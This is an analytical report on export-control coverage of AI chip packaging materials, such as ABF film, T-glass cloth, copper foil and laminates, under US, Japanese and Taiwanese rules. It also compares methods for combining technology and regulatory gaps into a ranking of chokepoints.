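Quartz cloth is a closer case because it is nearly pure silica. Textbook values for its stiffness (about 72 gigapascals) and density (about 2,200 kilograms per cubic metre) give a specific modulus of around 3.3 million metres. Published softening points for fused quartz fall on both sides of 1,649 °C, depending on the grade and the test. Some quartz cloth could therefore need a licence for China on national security grounds, even though T-glass cloth does not. Requiring one might achieve little, since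 Chinese producers already make a quartz cloth that Nvidia has certified.

### Fibres on the Japanese and Taiwanese lists

American law has little bearing on cloth that Nittobo weaves in Japan, so the Japanese list matters more. Japan and the United States take many of their entries from the same international agreements, and the numbers often match. A text of the Japanese list from about 2014, published by the Japan Machinery Center, a trade association, uses the same two fibre thresholds as 1C210. Item 4 applies them only to composite materials designed for long-range rockets and drones, so it would not cover a laminate core for an AI chip.

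The same text cites item 2, the nuclear section, for the definition of specific modulus, so item 2 probably has a fibre entry similar to the American one. If so, Nittobo might already need a Japanese licence to send T-glass yarn to China, for reasons unrelated to chips.

Other parts of the list use the word "fibre" more broadly. The Japan Machinery Center's 2010 guide to item 5, *輸出令別表第１の解釈*, includes fabrics in the definition. Its *輸出令別表第１ １６の項*, also from 2010, shows that item 16 named inorganic fibres in general, with no stiffness threshold, so T-glass cloth would have fitted the description. But item 16 is a catch-all category, which requires a licence only when the goods might contribute to weapons or certain military uses. A sale to a commercial substrate maker would not normally have needed one. Japan has amended its rules since 2010, so these texts are good evidence of how the list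 works but not of its current wording.

Taiwan's position is less clear. It probably uses similar fibre thresholds, because a CSIS survey that included Taiwan found that US allies all apply the lists from the main international agreements. This needs checking against Taiwan's current list, because Taiwan produces high-end cloth and Nittobo makes yarn there.

China has such a control as well. *Other short cut filaments subject to dual-use item control*, a page on the freight website JCtrans, gives a ten-digit Chinese customs code for short glass filaments that meet the same two thresholds. The code also shows that a government can separate glass by performance in its customs statistics, which is not possible with six-digit trade data.

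### ABF, copper foil and laminates

The US list has no known entry for ABF. The closest entry, 1C008, covers certain polymers in forms that include film. These polymers include bismaleimides and some polyimides, but not epoxy, the usual base of ABF. Ajinomoto doesn't publish its full recipes, so an outsider can't rule out that some version of the film contains a listed resin.

Searching the electronics entries for "substrate" can also mislead. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Updates on Semiconductor Controls*, a set of slides from 2025, describes three newer codes for chip materials. One of them, 3C907, covers a "substrate" with at least one epitaxial layer (a crystal layer grown on another crystal). This is a wafer for making chips, not a package substrate. The other two cover specially prepared compounds of silicon and germanium. None of the three describes insulating film, glass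 cloth, copper foil or laminate.

HVLP copper foil has no known entry on the control lists either. These lists tend to restrict metals for properties useful in weapons, such as strength, density or heat resistance. Copper foil's smoothness has mattered mainly to makers of high-speed circuit boards.

Copper-clad laminate (CCL) is more complicated because its ingredients can have different classifications. BT resin is named after bismaleimide and triazine, and 1C008 requires a licence to export bismaleimides to China if they can still be melted. A finished, cured laminate doesn't meet that condition. Prepreg, or resin-soaked cloth, has its own entry, 1C010, which covers it only if it has both a listed fibre and a listed or very heat-resistant resin. Prepreg made with ordinary glass wouldn't meet the fibre condition, but prepreg made from quartz cloth and bismaleimide resin might meet both.

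The US list also has an entry for composite laminates, 1A002. According to Bureau of Industry and Security guidance, whether carbon-fibre products in this category are controlled depends on the fibre's stiffness and strength and on the resin. Laminate made with ordinary glass is therefore probably not covered, even though its name seems to fit the entry.

| Material | US list | Japanese list | Taiwanese list | Best present answer |
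|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABF | No known entry, unless it contains a listed resin | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Probably open |
| T-glass | Yarn may need a licence for China; cloth probably doesn't | Yarn may be listed; cloth probably needs no licence for commercial customers | Probably similar fibre thresholds | Cloth probably open; yarn uncertain |
| HVLP copper foil | No known entry | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Probably open |
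| CCL | Probably unlisted with ordinary glass; uncertain with quartz cloth | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Ordinary grades probably open |

The control list may still cover a product with "no known entry", because the list is long and a general entry can cover a product without naming it. Only the manufacturer's data and, in doubtful cases, a government classification can determine whether the product is covered.

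Trade also provides some evidence. Ajinomoto's reported 30 percent cut in supplies to China implies that it had been selling film there and planned to continue, so Japan was evidently not blocking those sales. But the sales don't show whether Ajinomoto needed licences, since Japan could have required them and granted every one.

The limits of US jurisdiction also make these gaps harder to close from Washington. BIS slides describe a December 2024 foreign direct product rule for sales to certain Chinese chip factories. The rule covers only products in category 3B, which is chipmaking equipment, and it can apply to a machine merely because the machine contains a chip made with American technology. It can't cover cloth, which contains no chips and isn't in category 3B. A sale meant for Huawei would need a separate check, because BIS wrote another version of the rule for that company.

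The equipment rule also exempts most shipments from 33 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands but not Taiwan or South Korea. If BIS modeled a materials rule on this one, the new rule would restrict some Taiwanese cloth but not Nittobo's production in Japan.

### The rule of 19 November 2026

The newest US controls don't close the gap in materials. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is an interim final rule, which takes effect immediately while the public can still comment. It uses the term "Super Intelligence" where earlier rules used "artificial intelligence", following an executive order on terminology.

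Its main provision requires companies to get a licence to send advanced AI chips to certain data centres anywhere in the world. The requirement applies if the company sending the chips knows the centre will provide a significant volume of computing power to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS will review applications case by case. Commercial recommender systems, such as those online shops use to suggest products, are exempt.

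Morrison Foerster explains that "significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it processes. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. Linked data centres count together, so an operator cannot stay below the threshold by dividing its chips among several buildings. A data centre that was already above the threshold must obtain a licence within 90 days to keep serving these customers.

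The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. US-based companies are exempt if they meet reporting conditions.

A third provision affects chip factories and packaging companies. Under a rule from January 2025, BIS presumes that any logic chip made with a "16/14 nm" process or better is a restricted AI chip until the exporter shows otherwise. An approved packaging company could overcome this presumption by attesting, for example, that the finished chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors. The November rule leaves fewer ways to overcome it when the chip's designer is based in certain countries. The November rule also formally removes the worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips, which BIS never enforced.

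None of these provisions covers film, glass cloth, copper foil or laminate. The data-centre control applies to AI chips, computers that contain them, and related software and technology, but not to high-bandwidth memory sold separately. The provision on packaging companies is the most relevant to these materials because those companies mount chips on substrates, but it restricts what they may ship, not the materials they may buy.

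### What allied governments can do

If Washington has no jurisdiction over a material, an allied government has to act. CSIS compared the powers of the United States with those of its allies in March 2025:

| What a control targets | United States | Allies |
|---|---|---|
| Listed goods | Can add goods on its own | Generally can too |
| Named customers | Entity List includes Chinese chip and AI companies | EU has no such power in export law; Japan, South Korea and Taiwan have narrower ones |
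| Particular uses | Includes making advanced chips in China | Mostly weapons of mass destruction and military uses |
| Services by citizens and companies | Includes support for advanced chip production in China | Only services linked to weapons of mass destruction, though some countries have other laws |
| Goods made abroad | Foreign direct product rule | No real equivalent |

Japan could therefore restrict T-glass by adding it to its own export-control list, as it did in 2023 with 23 types of chipmaking equipment under a 1949 law. It didn't need agreement from the Wassenaar Arrangement, the main international body for dual-use controls, where adding an item can take up to three years and Russia can block it.

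Japan's other powers would be less useful. Its list of foreign customers contains organisations linked to weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses, not ordinary chip companies. Officials who wanted to block sales to Huawei but not to other Chinese buyers would have to require licences for the material and decide each application separately. Reuters reported in 2023 that Japan would not apply a presumption of denial to the equipment it had just listed, so a Japanese licence requirement may restrict sales less than an American one.

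Japan also couldn't easily control goods that its companies make abroad. When it tightened controls on several chemicals for South Korea in 2019, Japanese companies moved some production to their South Korean subsidiaries, according to a World Bank analysis cited by CSIS. Similarly, a Japanese control on T-glass might not cover Nittobo's production in Taiwan unless Taiwan adopted a similar rule or Japan also restricted the yarn and know-how sent there.

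Taiwan has gone further than most allies. CSIS describes it as a partial exception to the lack of China-wide controls on advanced chips. Taiwan also uses laws outside its export-control system to stop its citizens and companies from helping China's chip industry. Those laws might cover an engineer's work in a Chinese substrate factory, but they aren't evidence that Taiwan restricts exports of laminate or copper foil.

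CSIS concludes that missing legal powers only partly explain why allied controls are weaker. Governments also need the will to adopt a rule and the staff to enforce it. Japan seems to have the necessary legal power for T-glass, so an analyst should record "rule not adopted" rather than "no legal authority".

### Why an item is open

The reason for a gap determines what could close it. The Congressional Research Service's list of what remained open to China in August 2025 includes some advanced chips (through licences), equipment and tools, computing through third parties, technology for older chips, research and open-source technology, materials and intermediates, and training for Chinese staff. The list doesn't identify individual materials, so it only generally supports treating ABF or copper foil as open.

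Some goods, probably including ABF and HVLP foil, are uncontrolled because no control-list entry describes them. A government with jurisdiction could write a new entry, although omissions are sometimes deliberate. In October 2023, for example, BIS confirmed that it was leaving certain photomasks and testing equipment uncontrolled.

Other goods fall just outside a threshold. After the first chip controls in 2022, Nvidia made the A800 for China by slowing its connections to other chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. BIS closed this gap a year later. The gap for memory chips was harder to close. BIS slides indicate that a factory just outside the limits set in December 2024 could still make memory dies good enough for HBM3, a recent generation of high-bandwidth memory. Six weeks later, BIS tightened the limits to the level of the older HBM2. It also added a test based on the number of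 vertical connections through each die, because cell size and density alone couldn't separate HBM2 from ordinary memory. A threshold for glass cloth could leave a similar gap if a weaver designed a cloth that expanded slightly more than the limit but still kept most substrates flat.

A control can also cover a machine but leave out the services and parts that keep it useful. In testimony quoted by CSIS, the former US official Kevin Wolf noted that Japan and the Netherlands didn't restrict their citizens' work on advanced chip production in China. Their deal with Washington also lacked specific controls on goods used to make chipmaking equipment in China. Japanese and Dutch companies could therefore supply items and services that their American competitors could not. A rule on T-glass would have a similar gap if it covered finished cloth but allowed Nittobo to sell the yarn or teach a Chinese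 company to weave it.

The Entity List also leaves gaps because it restricts organizations by name. Huawei sold its Honor phone business to a Chinese state-backed group in November 2020, and BIS didn't add Honor to the list. Honor could then resume partnerships with American suppliers, even though Huawei had reportedly transferred some research teams to it.

When the rule already covers the trade, the problem is enforcement. BIS has had difficulty inspecting licensed users in China, and exporters are often liable only if they knew, or had reason to know, where the goods would end up. In May 2025 BIS concluded that Huawei had developed its Ascend AI chips in violation of US controls. Listing those chips' inputs again would have made no difference, but more inspectors or tougher penalties might have helped.

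### AMD's licence to Tongfu

Export controls cannot reach some technology because it has already been transferred. *The Chip Packaging IP That Export Controls Cannot Reach* (Wilcox, 2026) describes how the American chip company AMD sold 85 percent of its two packaging plants, in Suzhou, China, and Penang, Malaysia, to the Chinese company Tongfu Microelectronics in 2016 for about $371 million. China's national chip investment fund provided roughly three quarters of the money. The US committee that reviews foreign investments did not examine the sale because packaging then seemed a routine, low-value part of chipmaking.

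AMD also licensed the plants to use its packaging technology. The licence is free, permanent and irrevocable, and remains in force even if AMD sells its remaining 15 percent stake. It is non-transferable and covers only the two plants, but they may use the technology for other customers as well as AMD. Tongfu named HiSilicon, Huawei's chip design company, as an important customer in its filing to the Chinese securities regulator.

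BIS began using a list of approved packaging companies in 2025. No mainland Chinese packager is on it, and an advanced chip that passes through an unapproved packager can need a licence. These rules can stop some chips from reaching Tongfu, but Wilcox argues that they can't control how Tongfu uses AMD's technology for other customers. Washington would have the least influence over a chip made and packaged entirely within China.

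It is uncertain how much the licence helps China with AI chips. No public filing that Wilcox reviewed shows Tongfu using AMD's technology for another customer, and Tongfu has declined to say whether the Penang plant packages Huawei's Ascend chips. The licence covers technology that AMD used at the plants in 2016, whereas AMD's MI300X accelerator uses more advanced packaging from TSMC. Wilcox considers the older methods a foundation for advanced packaging, which is plausible, but Tongfu would still have had to develop or obtain the later steps.

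The US government could still restrict new equipment, software and technical help for Tongfu, but the company's engineers would keep the knowledge they already have. Such restrictions would also hurt AMD, which bought $1.5 billion of services from the joint venture in the first nine months of 2025. According to Wilcox, no other supplier could take over that volume for AMD's main processors.

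## How the two gaps are combined into a ranking

By this stage an analyst knows how far Chinese producers of each input lag and how much of the trade in it is still unrestricted. The two findings often suggest opposite priorities, so the analyst needs a rule for combining them.

No known study scores the same inputs on both gaps and then combines the scores. Khan comes closest, with an appendix that lists chokepoints and summarises how far export controls exploited each one in 2021. The US House Select Committee on China connects the two gaps without scoring them, arguing that China's weakness in chipmaking equipment gives the United States an advantage that gaps in policy and enforcement have partly wasted. A combined score is therefore a reconstruction of steps that analysts usually take one at a time.

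### Average, product and filter

Suppose both gaps run from 0 to 1. A technology gap of 0 means that Chinese producers match the best foreign ones, and 1 means that they can't make the input at all. A regulatory gap of 0 means that export rules restrict all of the trade, and 1 means that they restrict none of it. There are three simple ways to combine the two:

average = (technology gap + regulatory gap) / 2

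product = technology gap × regulatory gap

filter = drop every input whose technology gap is below a threshold, then rank the rest by regulatory gap

The choice can change the result, as two invented inputs show:

| | Technology gap | Regulatory gap | Average | Product | Filter at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input X | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.625 | 0.285 | Kept |
| Input Y | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.30 | Removed |

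X ranks first on the average, Y ranks first on the product, and the filter removes Y altogether.

Averaging the two gaps has a serious fault here, because a high score on one makes up for a low score on the other. A machine that China can't make but that every government already restricts scores 1 on the technology gap and 0 on the regulatory gap. An ordinary good that China makes well and can buy freely scores 0 and 1. Both average 0.5, so they would rank above an input that scores 0.45 on each gap, even though the third is the only one where a new rule would deny China anything.

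The product avoids this because it is zero whenever either gap is zero. If the analyst defines the technology gap as the share of lost imports that Chinese factories couldn't replace within, say, two years, the product is also the share of current imports that a complete new control would deny China. Suppose China imports 100 units each of X and Y. For X, 30 units are still unrestricted and China couldn't replace 95 percent of them, so the control would deny it 28.5 units. For Y, the figures are 60 units and 50 percent, so the control would deny it 30 units. This interpretation doesn't hold if the technology gap is scored from years or product generations, because such a score isn't a share of imports.

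A filter is easier to explain to an official, since it gives a plain reason for leaving an input off the list. But it treats a technology gap of 0.69 very differently from one of 0.71. Moving the threshold can also reverse a ranking. At a threshold of 0.5, Y returns to the list and takes first place, because its regulatory gap is twice as large as X's.

The analyst can also weight the two gaps differently in the average. X ranks above Y whenever the technology gap has more than 40 percent of the weight, so an analyst who cares mainly about legal coverage could rank Y above X without changing any scores.

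Multiplying the two gap scores is the best of the three methods for choosing new controls. Filtering is a reasonable first pass when the scores are too rough to multiply. Averaging suits other purposes, such as the Rhodium Group's comparison of whole layers of the AI industry, where strength in one product can offset weakness in another.

### Five inputs scored for illustration

The scores in this example are rough judgments to illustrate the arithmetic, and another analyst could defend quite different ones. They cover the four materials and the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine, which is fully controlled. Its sale to China has been off limits since 2019, according to Tech Policy Press.

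| Input | Technology gap | Regulatory gap | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABF | 0.90 | 0.95 | China meets under 5 percent of its own need; no known control |
| T-glass cloth | 0.80 | 0.85 | Chinese yields are too low, but quartz cloth may be a substitute; yarn may need a licence |
| HVLP copper foil | 0.40 | 0.95 | A Chinese company may already supply foil for Nvidia's servers; no known control |
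| CCL | 0.20 | 0.90 | China has a large producer of high-speed grades; some quartz grades may need a licence |
| EUV machine | 1.00 | 0.00 | China cannot make it and cannot buy it |

Multiplying the two gaps gives 0.86 for ABF, 0.68 for T-glass, 0.38 for foil, 0.18 for laminate and zero for the machine. Averaging them gives the same order, but the machine scores 0.50, just behind laminate at 0.55. If the technology gap had two thirds of the weight in the average, the machine would rise to third place, ahead of foil and laminate.

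A threshold of 0.7 on the technology gap alone removes foil and laminate but keeps the machine. The analyst needs a second threshold, on the regulatory gap, to remove inputs that the rules already cover.

The T-glass score is the most open to dispute. The news site t.media puts Nittobo's share of T-glass for ABF substrates at roughly 70 percent, rather than the usually cited 90, and names a Chinese company, Grace Fabric, as a possible new source in 2027. If Grace Fabric succeeded and the technology gap fell to 0.50, the product of the two gaps would drop to 0.43. T-glass would still rank above foil, but the filter would remove it.

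The ranking also depends on how broadly the analyst defines an input. Immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines are less advanced than EUV machines, but China depends heavily on them too. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) reports that Chinese buyers accounted for 70 percent of the Dutch company ASML's sales of immersion DUV machines in 2024. ASML shipped the machines legally, and Chinese chipmakers upgraded them to produce chips that previously required EUV. Tech Policy Press reports that most Chinese chip factories could still buy DUV machines in 2026.

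Suppose the analyst gives immersion machines a technology gap of 0.90 and a regulatory gap of 0.60. The product is 0.54, which would rank immersion machines between T-glass and foil. But if the analyst combines them with EUV machines, which are already fully controlled, in a single "lithography" entry and averages the scores, the entry has gaps of 0.95 and 0.30, the same as input X. Its product is only 0.285, so the ranking no longer shows that immersion machines are a strong candidate.

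### Adding importance and cooperation

The two gaps don't measure how much AI output depends on an input or whether the governments that could restrict it would do so. Both factors can be scored in the same way. Importance is the share of AI server production that would stop without the input, and cooperation is the share of the input's world supply that comes from countries whose governments would join an export control.

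| Input | Importance | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| ABF | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| T-glass cloth | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| HVLP copper foil | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| CCL | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| EUV machine | 0.90 | 1.00 |

These scores are also illustrative, and they assume that Japan and Taiwan would both take part, which neither has promised. Foil gets a lower importance score than laminate because a server maker could use rougher foil and accept slower or shorter connections, while no server works without some kind of laminate.

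The next table compares a simple average of the four scores with averages that give one criterion 40 percent of the weight and the others 20 percent each. The last row shows the product of all four scores.

| Rule | ABF | T-glass | Foil | CCL | EUV machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| More weight on technology gap | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
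| More weight on regulatory gap | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| More weight on importance | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| More weight on cooperation | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| Product | 0.77 | 0.49 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.00 |

ABF comes first and T-glass second in every row. ABF scores higher than T-glass on all four criteria, so no choice of weights could reverse their order. But the EUV machine would overtake T-glass if the regulatory gap had less than about 14 percent of the weight and the other three criteria shared the rest equally.

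The lower places in the ranking depend on the rule used. The machine is third in four of the five averages and last in the other, and foil and laminate swap places when importance has more weight. Adding criteria has made the average work less well. The machine was last when only the two gaps counted, with equal weight, but its high scores for importance and cooperation now lift it to third.

Changing the weights tests only part of the uncertainty, because the scores themselves may be wrong. Under the four-way product, ABF would lose first place to T-glass if ABF's technology gap were below about 0.57 instead of 0.90. That could happen if the Chinese films now in small-batch supply passed qualification for large packages. T-glass would keep second place until its technology gap fell to about 0.30. Foil would drop behind laminate if foil's technology gap fell to 0.25, which is quite possible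 if a Chinese company does supply Nvidia's servers. The top two places are therefore fairly secure on this evidence, but the order of foil and laminate is close to a guess.

Japan's decision matters more than any of these changes. If Japan did not join the controls, the cooperation scores might fall to 0.02 for ABF, 0.10 for T-glass, 0.20 for foil and 0.55 for laminate. The products used to rank them would then be 0.02, 0.06, 0.05 and 0.09. Laminate would move into first place, although nothing about it has improved. These low scores suggest that none of the four controls would achieve much without Japan. Because a ranking puts something first even when every score is low, the analyst has to look at the size of the scores as well as their order.

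### CSET's ordering of chokepoints

Published rankings mostly rely on argument instead of arithmetic. CSET's *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States* ranks lithography equipment as the primary chokepoint in China's AI chip supply chain, followed by equipment for deposition (adding thin layers to a wafer), etching and process control. It puts lithography first because only Dutch and Japanese companies sell the essential machines and China very likely won't build a competitive industry within a decade. China lacks skilled staff, the technology is complex, and the existing suppliers have the advantages of a monopoly. These reasons correspond to the technology gap and the number of governments that would have to cooperate.

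Khan's 2021 brief turns a similar ordering into a decision tree with three goals. The main goal is to slow China's construction of advanced chip factories. If that fails or is politically impossible, governments should try to slow improvements in Chinese chip design by restricting design software and intellectual property. If either approach keeps China dependent on imported chips, governments should control access to those chips for dangerous uses and allow ordinary civilian sales.

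For slowing factory construction, Khan sets out these options:

- **1A:** restrict only lithography machines.
- **1B:** restrict other chipmaking equipment, such as advanced etching tools, ion implanters and inspection machines.
- **1C:** restrict both.
- **2:** restrict photomasks (the patterned plates used in lithography), photoresists and the machines that make photomasks.
- **3:** restrict design software supplied to Chinese chip factories.

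The choice among the equipment options depends largely on who will cooperate. Option 1A is simple and requires Washington to persuade only the Netherlands and Japan. Lithography machines are also closely tied to particular generations of chip, and a factory that can't get them has no reason to buy the other machines for the same production line. Option 1B is for use if the Netherlands refuses. Khan expects it to be more complicated and perhaps shorter-lived, because China has better prospects of developing these other machines.

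Option 1C is insurance against China developing its own lithography machines. If governments restricted only lithography, China could concentrate its subsidies there and import everything else it needed. Replacing every type of machine at once would be much harder. Under Option 1C, the United States would also restrict its own companies' products, which might make the Dutch and Japanese governments more willing to restrict theirs. Scoring each item separately misses these effects, because the value of restricting an etching machine depends partly on whether lithography is already restricted.

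Khan also notes that controls on materials can take effect faster than controls on machines. A factory can go on using a machine it already owns, but it uses up photoresist continually and has to buy more. The same is true of ABF and glass cloth. An analyst who wants a control to work quickly could therefore add speed of effect as another criterion.

Before any of these options applies, Khan requires that all the countries that produce the item join the control and that China be unable to produce it. If either condition fails, the item should not be controlled, however well it scores elsewhere. Laminate would fail, while ABF might pass if Japan agreed, though the second condition could be disputed because China produces a small amount.

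The value of a control also depends on its technical threshold. Khan compares four possible thresholds, measured by the generation of chip that the restricted equipment can make. A smaller number of nanometres (nm) means a more advanced generation.

| Restrict equipment for chips at or below | Cost of using chips outside the limit, compared with 5 nm | Projected Chinese equipment market affected in 2021 |
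|---|---|---|
| 45 nm | 25 times as high | $9.6 billion |
| 28 nm | 13 times as high | $7.5 billion |
| 16 nm | 5 times as high | $1.1 billion |
| 5 nm | Less than twice as high | None |

A wider control denies China more but puts more foreign sales at risk. Khan calls a 45 nm limit the boldest choice but prefers 28 or 16 nm as more likely to stay effective. China already had many factories at 45 nm, so a ban at that node would come too late to affect much of its supply. Moving the limit from 28 to 16 nm shrinks the affected market by 85 percent but lets China keep building much better chips. Scoring "lithography" or "etching" only as a whole would miss this choice.

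### The Tony Blair Institute's three tests

The Tony Blair Institute's *Technological Chokepoints* (Sim, Smith and Kakkad, 2026) presents a more recent framework, designed mainly to help middle powers decide which of their own dependencies deserve attention. Its criteria are how exposed a country is, how much the technology matters and whether the government can realistically do anything about the dependency.

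Each test has four indicators, which the analyst scores from 1 (very low risk) to 5 (very high risk):

| Test | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Exposure | Availability of substitutes, time to replace, supplier concentration, switching costs |
| Strategic importance | Military or intelligence use, political alignment of suppliers, effect on other sectors, importance for future innovation |
| Feasibility of intervention | Building at home, buying from allies, shaping the market, bargaining with strengths in other supply chains |

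The framework describes what each score means for every indicator. For example, a time to replace of a few months scores 2, and one to three years scores 4. The analyst identifies the main constraint, picks the closest description, justifies the choice in one or two sentences and records a level of confidence. If two scores seem to fit, the analyst should choose the lower one unless there is a clear reason not to. Exposure and importance are scored before feasibility, so that the prospect of an easy remedy doesn't influence the first two scores.

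Sim and colleagues then match combinations of results to policies instead of adding up the scores. When exposure and importance are both high, they recommend targeted intervention if the government has practical means to act, and "managed dependence" if it doesn't. When exposure is high but importance is low, they recommend restraint.

Sim and colleagues' British case shows why feasibility needs its own test. Amazon and Microsoft take about 70 to 80 percent of revenue in the UK cloud infrastructure market, fewer than 1 percent of customers switch provider in a year, and hospitals, banks and government services depend on these systems. A ranking based on exposure and importance alone would put cloud computing near the top. But the UK accounts for only about 3 percent of world demand, and a domestic provider, UKCloud, collapsed. Sim and colleagues therefore advise against trying to build a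 national alternative and recommend limited steps to make switching easier.

The framework can also be used in reverse, to find a country's leverage over others. Sim and colleagues do this for the Netherlands by assessing other countries' exposure to ASML, which has no commercial rival in EUV machines. That exposure is extreme, but the Netherlands depends on the United States for its security, and ASML needs its few large customers. The case supports keeping the leverage as a deterrent instead of using it routinely.

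An analyst using this framework to choose export controls would have to add a measure of the regulatory gap, because none of the 12 indicators captures how much of the trade is already restricted by export rules. Without that measure, an EUV machine would stay at the top of the list however tightly governments controlled it. The feasibility test is still worth borrowing. It partly overlaps with the cooperation score but also prompts the analyst to ask whether an ally has reason to refuse.

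Chinese researchers are also working on how to select export controls. Record China (2026) reports that a paper in the *Bulletin of the Chinese Academy of Sciences* proposed restricting exports of 63 technologies, including rare earths and quantum communication. The selection framework draws partly on American practice, which emphasizes dual-use goods and basic technologies that could shape future industries. According to The Star's *China team drafts ‘comprehensive’ sanctions list targeting US, allies* (2026), the list covers technologies that are sensitive or in which China is globally competitive. Trivium, a China research firm, sees the paper as a sign that senior technical advisers are rethinking China's export controls on industrial technology, which are less visible than its restrictions on minerals. The list is a proposal from researchers, but it suggests that China may one day rank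 American dependencies by a similar method.

### False precision and double counting

A score of 0.285 looks like a measurement even if someone guessed the numbers behind it. In the first example, Y's product is 0.015 higher than X's, and raising X's regulatory gap from 0.30 to 0.32 would put X ahead. If each score could be wrong by 0.10 in either direction, X's product could range from 0.17 to 0.40 and Y's from 0.20 to 0.42, so X and Y should be treated as tied.

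Sim and colleagues avoid detailed numerical modelling because, they argue, factors such as switching costs and the risk of coercion can't be measured in a stable way, and false precision would add errors. They expect two analysts to be able to follow and challenge each other's reasoning, not to arrive at identical scores.

The five-point scale is also ordinal, so it gives an order but not equal distances between scores. For example, a score of 2 might mean that an input takes three months to replace and a score of 4 that it takes three years, which is 12 times as long. Multiplying such scores, or averaging them to two decimal places, treats them as measured quantities. An analyst with evidence of this quality would do better to sort inputs into a few groups, such as strong, possible and weak candidates.

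Double counting is harder to notice. China's low output of ABF raises its foreign dependence, the concentration of its suppliers and its technology gap. If an analyst gives these three measures and the regulatory gap equal weight, three quarters of the weight falls on closely related facts.

This can change a ranking. Suppose an analyst adds a foreign-dependence score to the example of X and Y, and it matches the technology gap for both. X's product becomes 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.30 = 0.27, and Y's becomes 0.50 × 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.15. X now has a clear lead, although the analyst has learned nothing new about either input.

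Sim and colleagues try to prevent such overlaps by defining each indicator narrowly. The availability of substitutes covers only whether alternatives exist, time to replace only how long a change would take, and switching costs only the burden of making it. This helps, but the indicators will still tend to rise together, because a monopolist's product usually has few substitutes and takes a long time to replace. Leaving out one indicator at a time would show whether the order depends on any one of them.

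The regulatory gap and the cooperation score can overlap as well, so the analyst should base the cooperation score only on supply that is still uncontrolled. Suppose three countries supply 50, 30 and 20 percent of a material. The largest supplier already restricts all its exports, so the regulatory gap is 0.50. The two largest are willing to cooperate, but a new agreement could restrict only the second country's 30 percent. That is 30/50 of the uncontrolled supply, so the cooperation score is 0.60, and multiplying it by the regulatory gap gives the correct 0.30. A cooperation score based on total supply would be 0.80, and the product would overstate the additional supply that could be restricted as 40 percent.

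### Inputs that matter only together

Scoring inputs one by one assumes that each has an independent effect, which is often wrong in manufacturing because one missing input can stop production even if everything else is available. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) cites OECD estimates that chipmaking can involve more than 1,000 steps and, for some chips, up to 500 specialised chemicals. If factories need every one of those chemicals, each chemical deserves the highest score for importance, and importance no longer helps to choose among them.

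Package substrates illustrate the problem. Each needs both film and cloth, so the number a factory can make is

output = minimum (substrates the film can cover, substrates the cloth can cover)

Suppose Chinese factories have enough ABF for 100,000 substrates but only enough T-glass for 60,000, so they can make 60,000. A 30 percent cut in ABF leaves enough for 70,000, so output doesn't change. A 30 percent cut in T-glass reduces output to 42,000. ABF has the higher score in the illustrative ranking, but here a partial restriction on T-glass would reduce output far more. The opposite would be true if ABF were the scarcer material.

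A company that wants more substrates has to secure all the materials for them, and Tom's Hardware reports a warning that copper foil, laminates and solder mask (a board's protective coating) could be the next to run short. A government that wants to stop production needs, in principle, to block the supply of only one material. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Weakest Link* applies the same reasoning to whole AI systems, which need energy, data and talent as well as computing power.

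Small inputs can also have effects several steps along the supply chain. The Rhodium Group warns that assessing minerals one at a time misses these effects, and gives germanium as an example. The world produces very little germanium, about 79 percent of it in China. But it goes into the cores of fibre-optic cables, and a rack of AI processors can need dozens of times as much fibre as an ordinary server rack. Scoring germanium by the size of its market would therefore greatly understate its importance.

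Substitutes create the opposite problem. If a factory could use either Ajinomoto's film or Sekisui's, restricting one would achieve little as long as the other company had spare capacity. Each film would look unimportant when assessed alone, but a control on both might stop production. The ranking should therefore list insulating film of sufficient quality rather than ABF alone. T-glass and quartz cloth may belong together for the same reason, and their combined entry would have a smaller technology gap.

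Scoring every combination isn't practical, since even ten inputs make 45 pairs and 120 groups of three. Most combinations have no special connection, so the analyst can concentrate on materials that go into the same part and on products that could replace each other. The supply-chain map already shows many of these.

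## How a ranking becomes a decision about controls

ABF came first in the illustrative ranking, but a high score alone doesn't justify restricting it. Officials also have to estimate how much AI computing power China would lose, how soon, and how much harm the restriction would do to everyone else. They also need to know which governments would have to agree to it.

How much computing power a control denies China depends on where China gets that power. A control on film or glass cloth affects only the chips that China packages itself, not those it imports finished or rents in foreign data centres. In April 2026 the House Select Committee on the CCP cited an official American estimate that Huawei could make no more than about 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025. Huawei's leading chip is roughly comparable to Nvidia's H100. The committee also cited reports that more than 400,000 of Nvidia's H200s,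 a somewhat better chip, could reach Chinese companies under the looser licensing policy of January 2026. Stopping all of Huawei's 2025 production would therefore have deprived China of less computing power than those licences could add. Controls on inputs will matter more if Chinese output grows to millions of chips by 2027, which is within the range of Rhodium's forecasts.

Even for chips made in China, a cut in the supply of film would change little if high-bandwidth memory ran out first. According to the committee, China has virtually no domestic supply of this memory.

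### Chips, machines, parts and materials

A government can apply a control at several points in the supply chain, and each has different practical weaknesses.

| Control on | Speed of effect | Stockpiling | Detecting diversion | Harm to civilian buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished AI chips | Fast for new data centres; installed chips keep working | Expensive, and the chips soon age | Hard, because chips are small and customers can use them remotely | Moderate; a threshold can exempt weaker chips |
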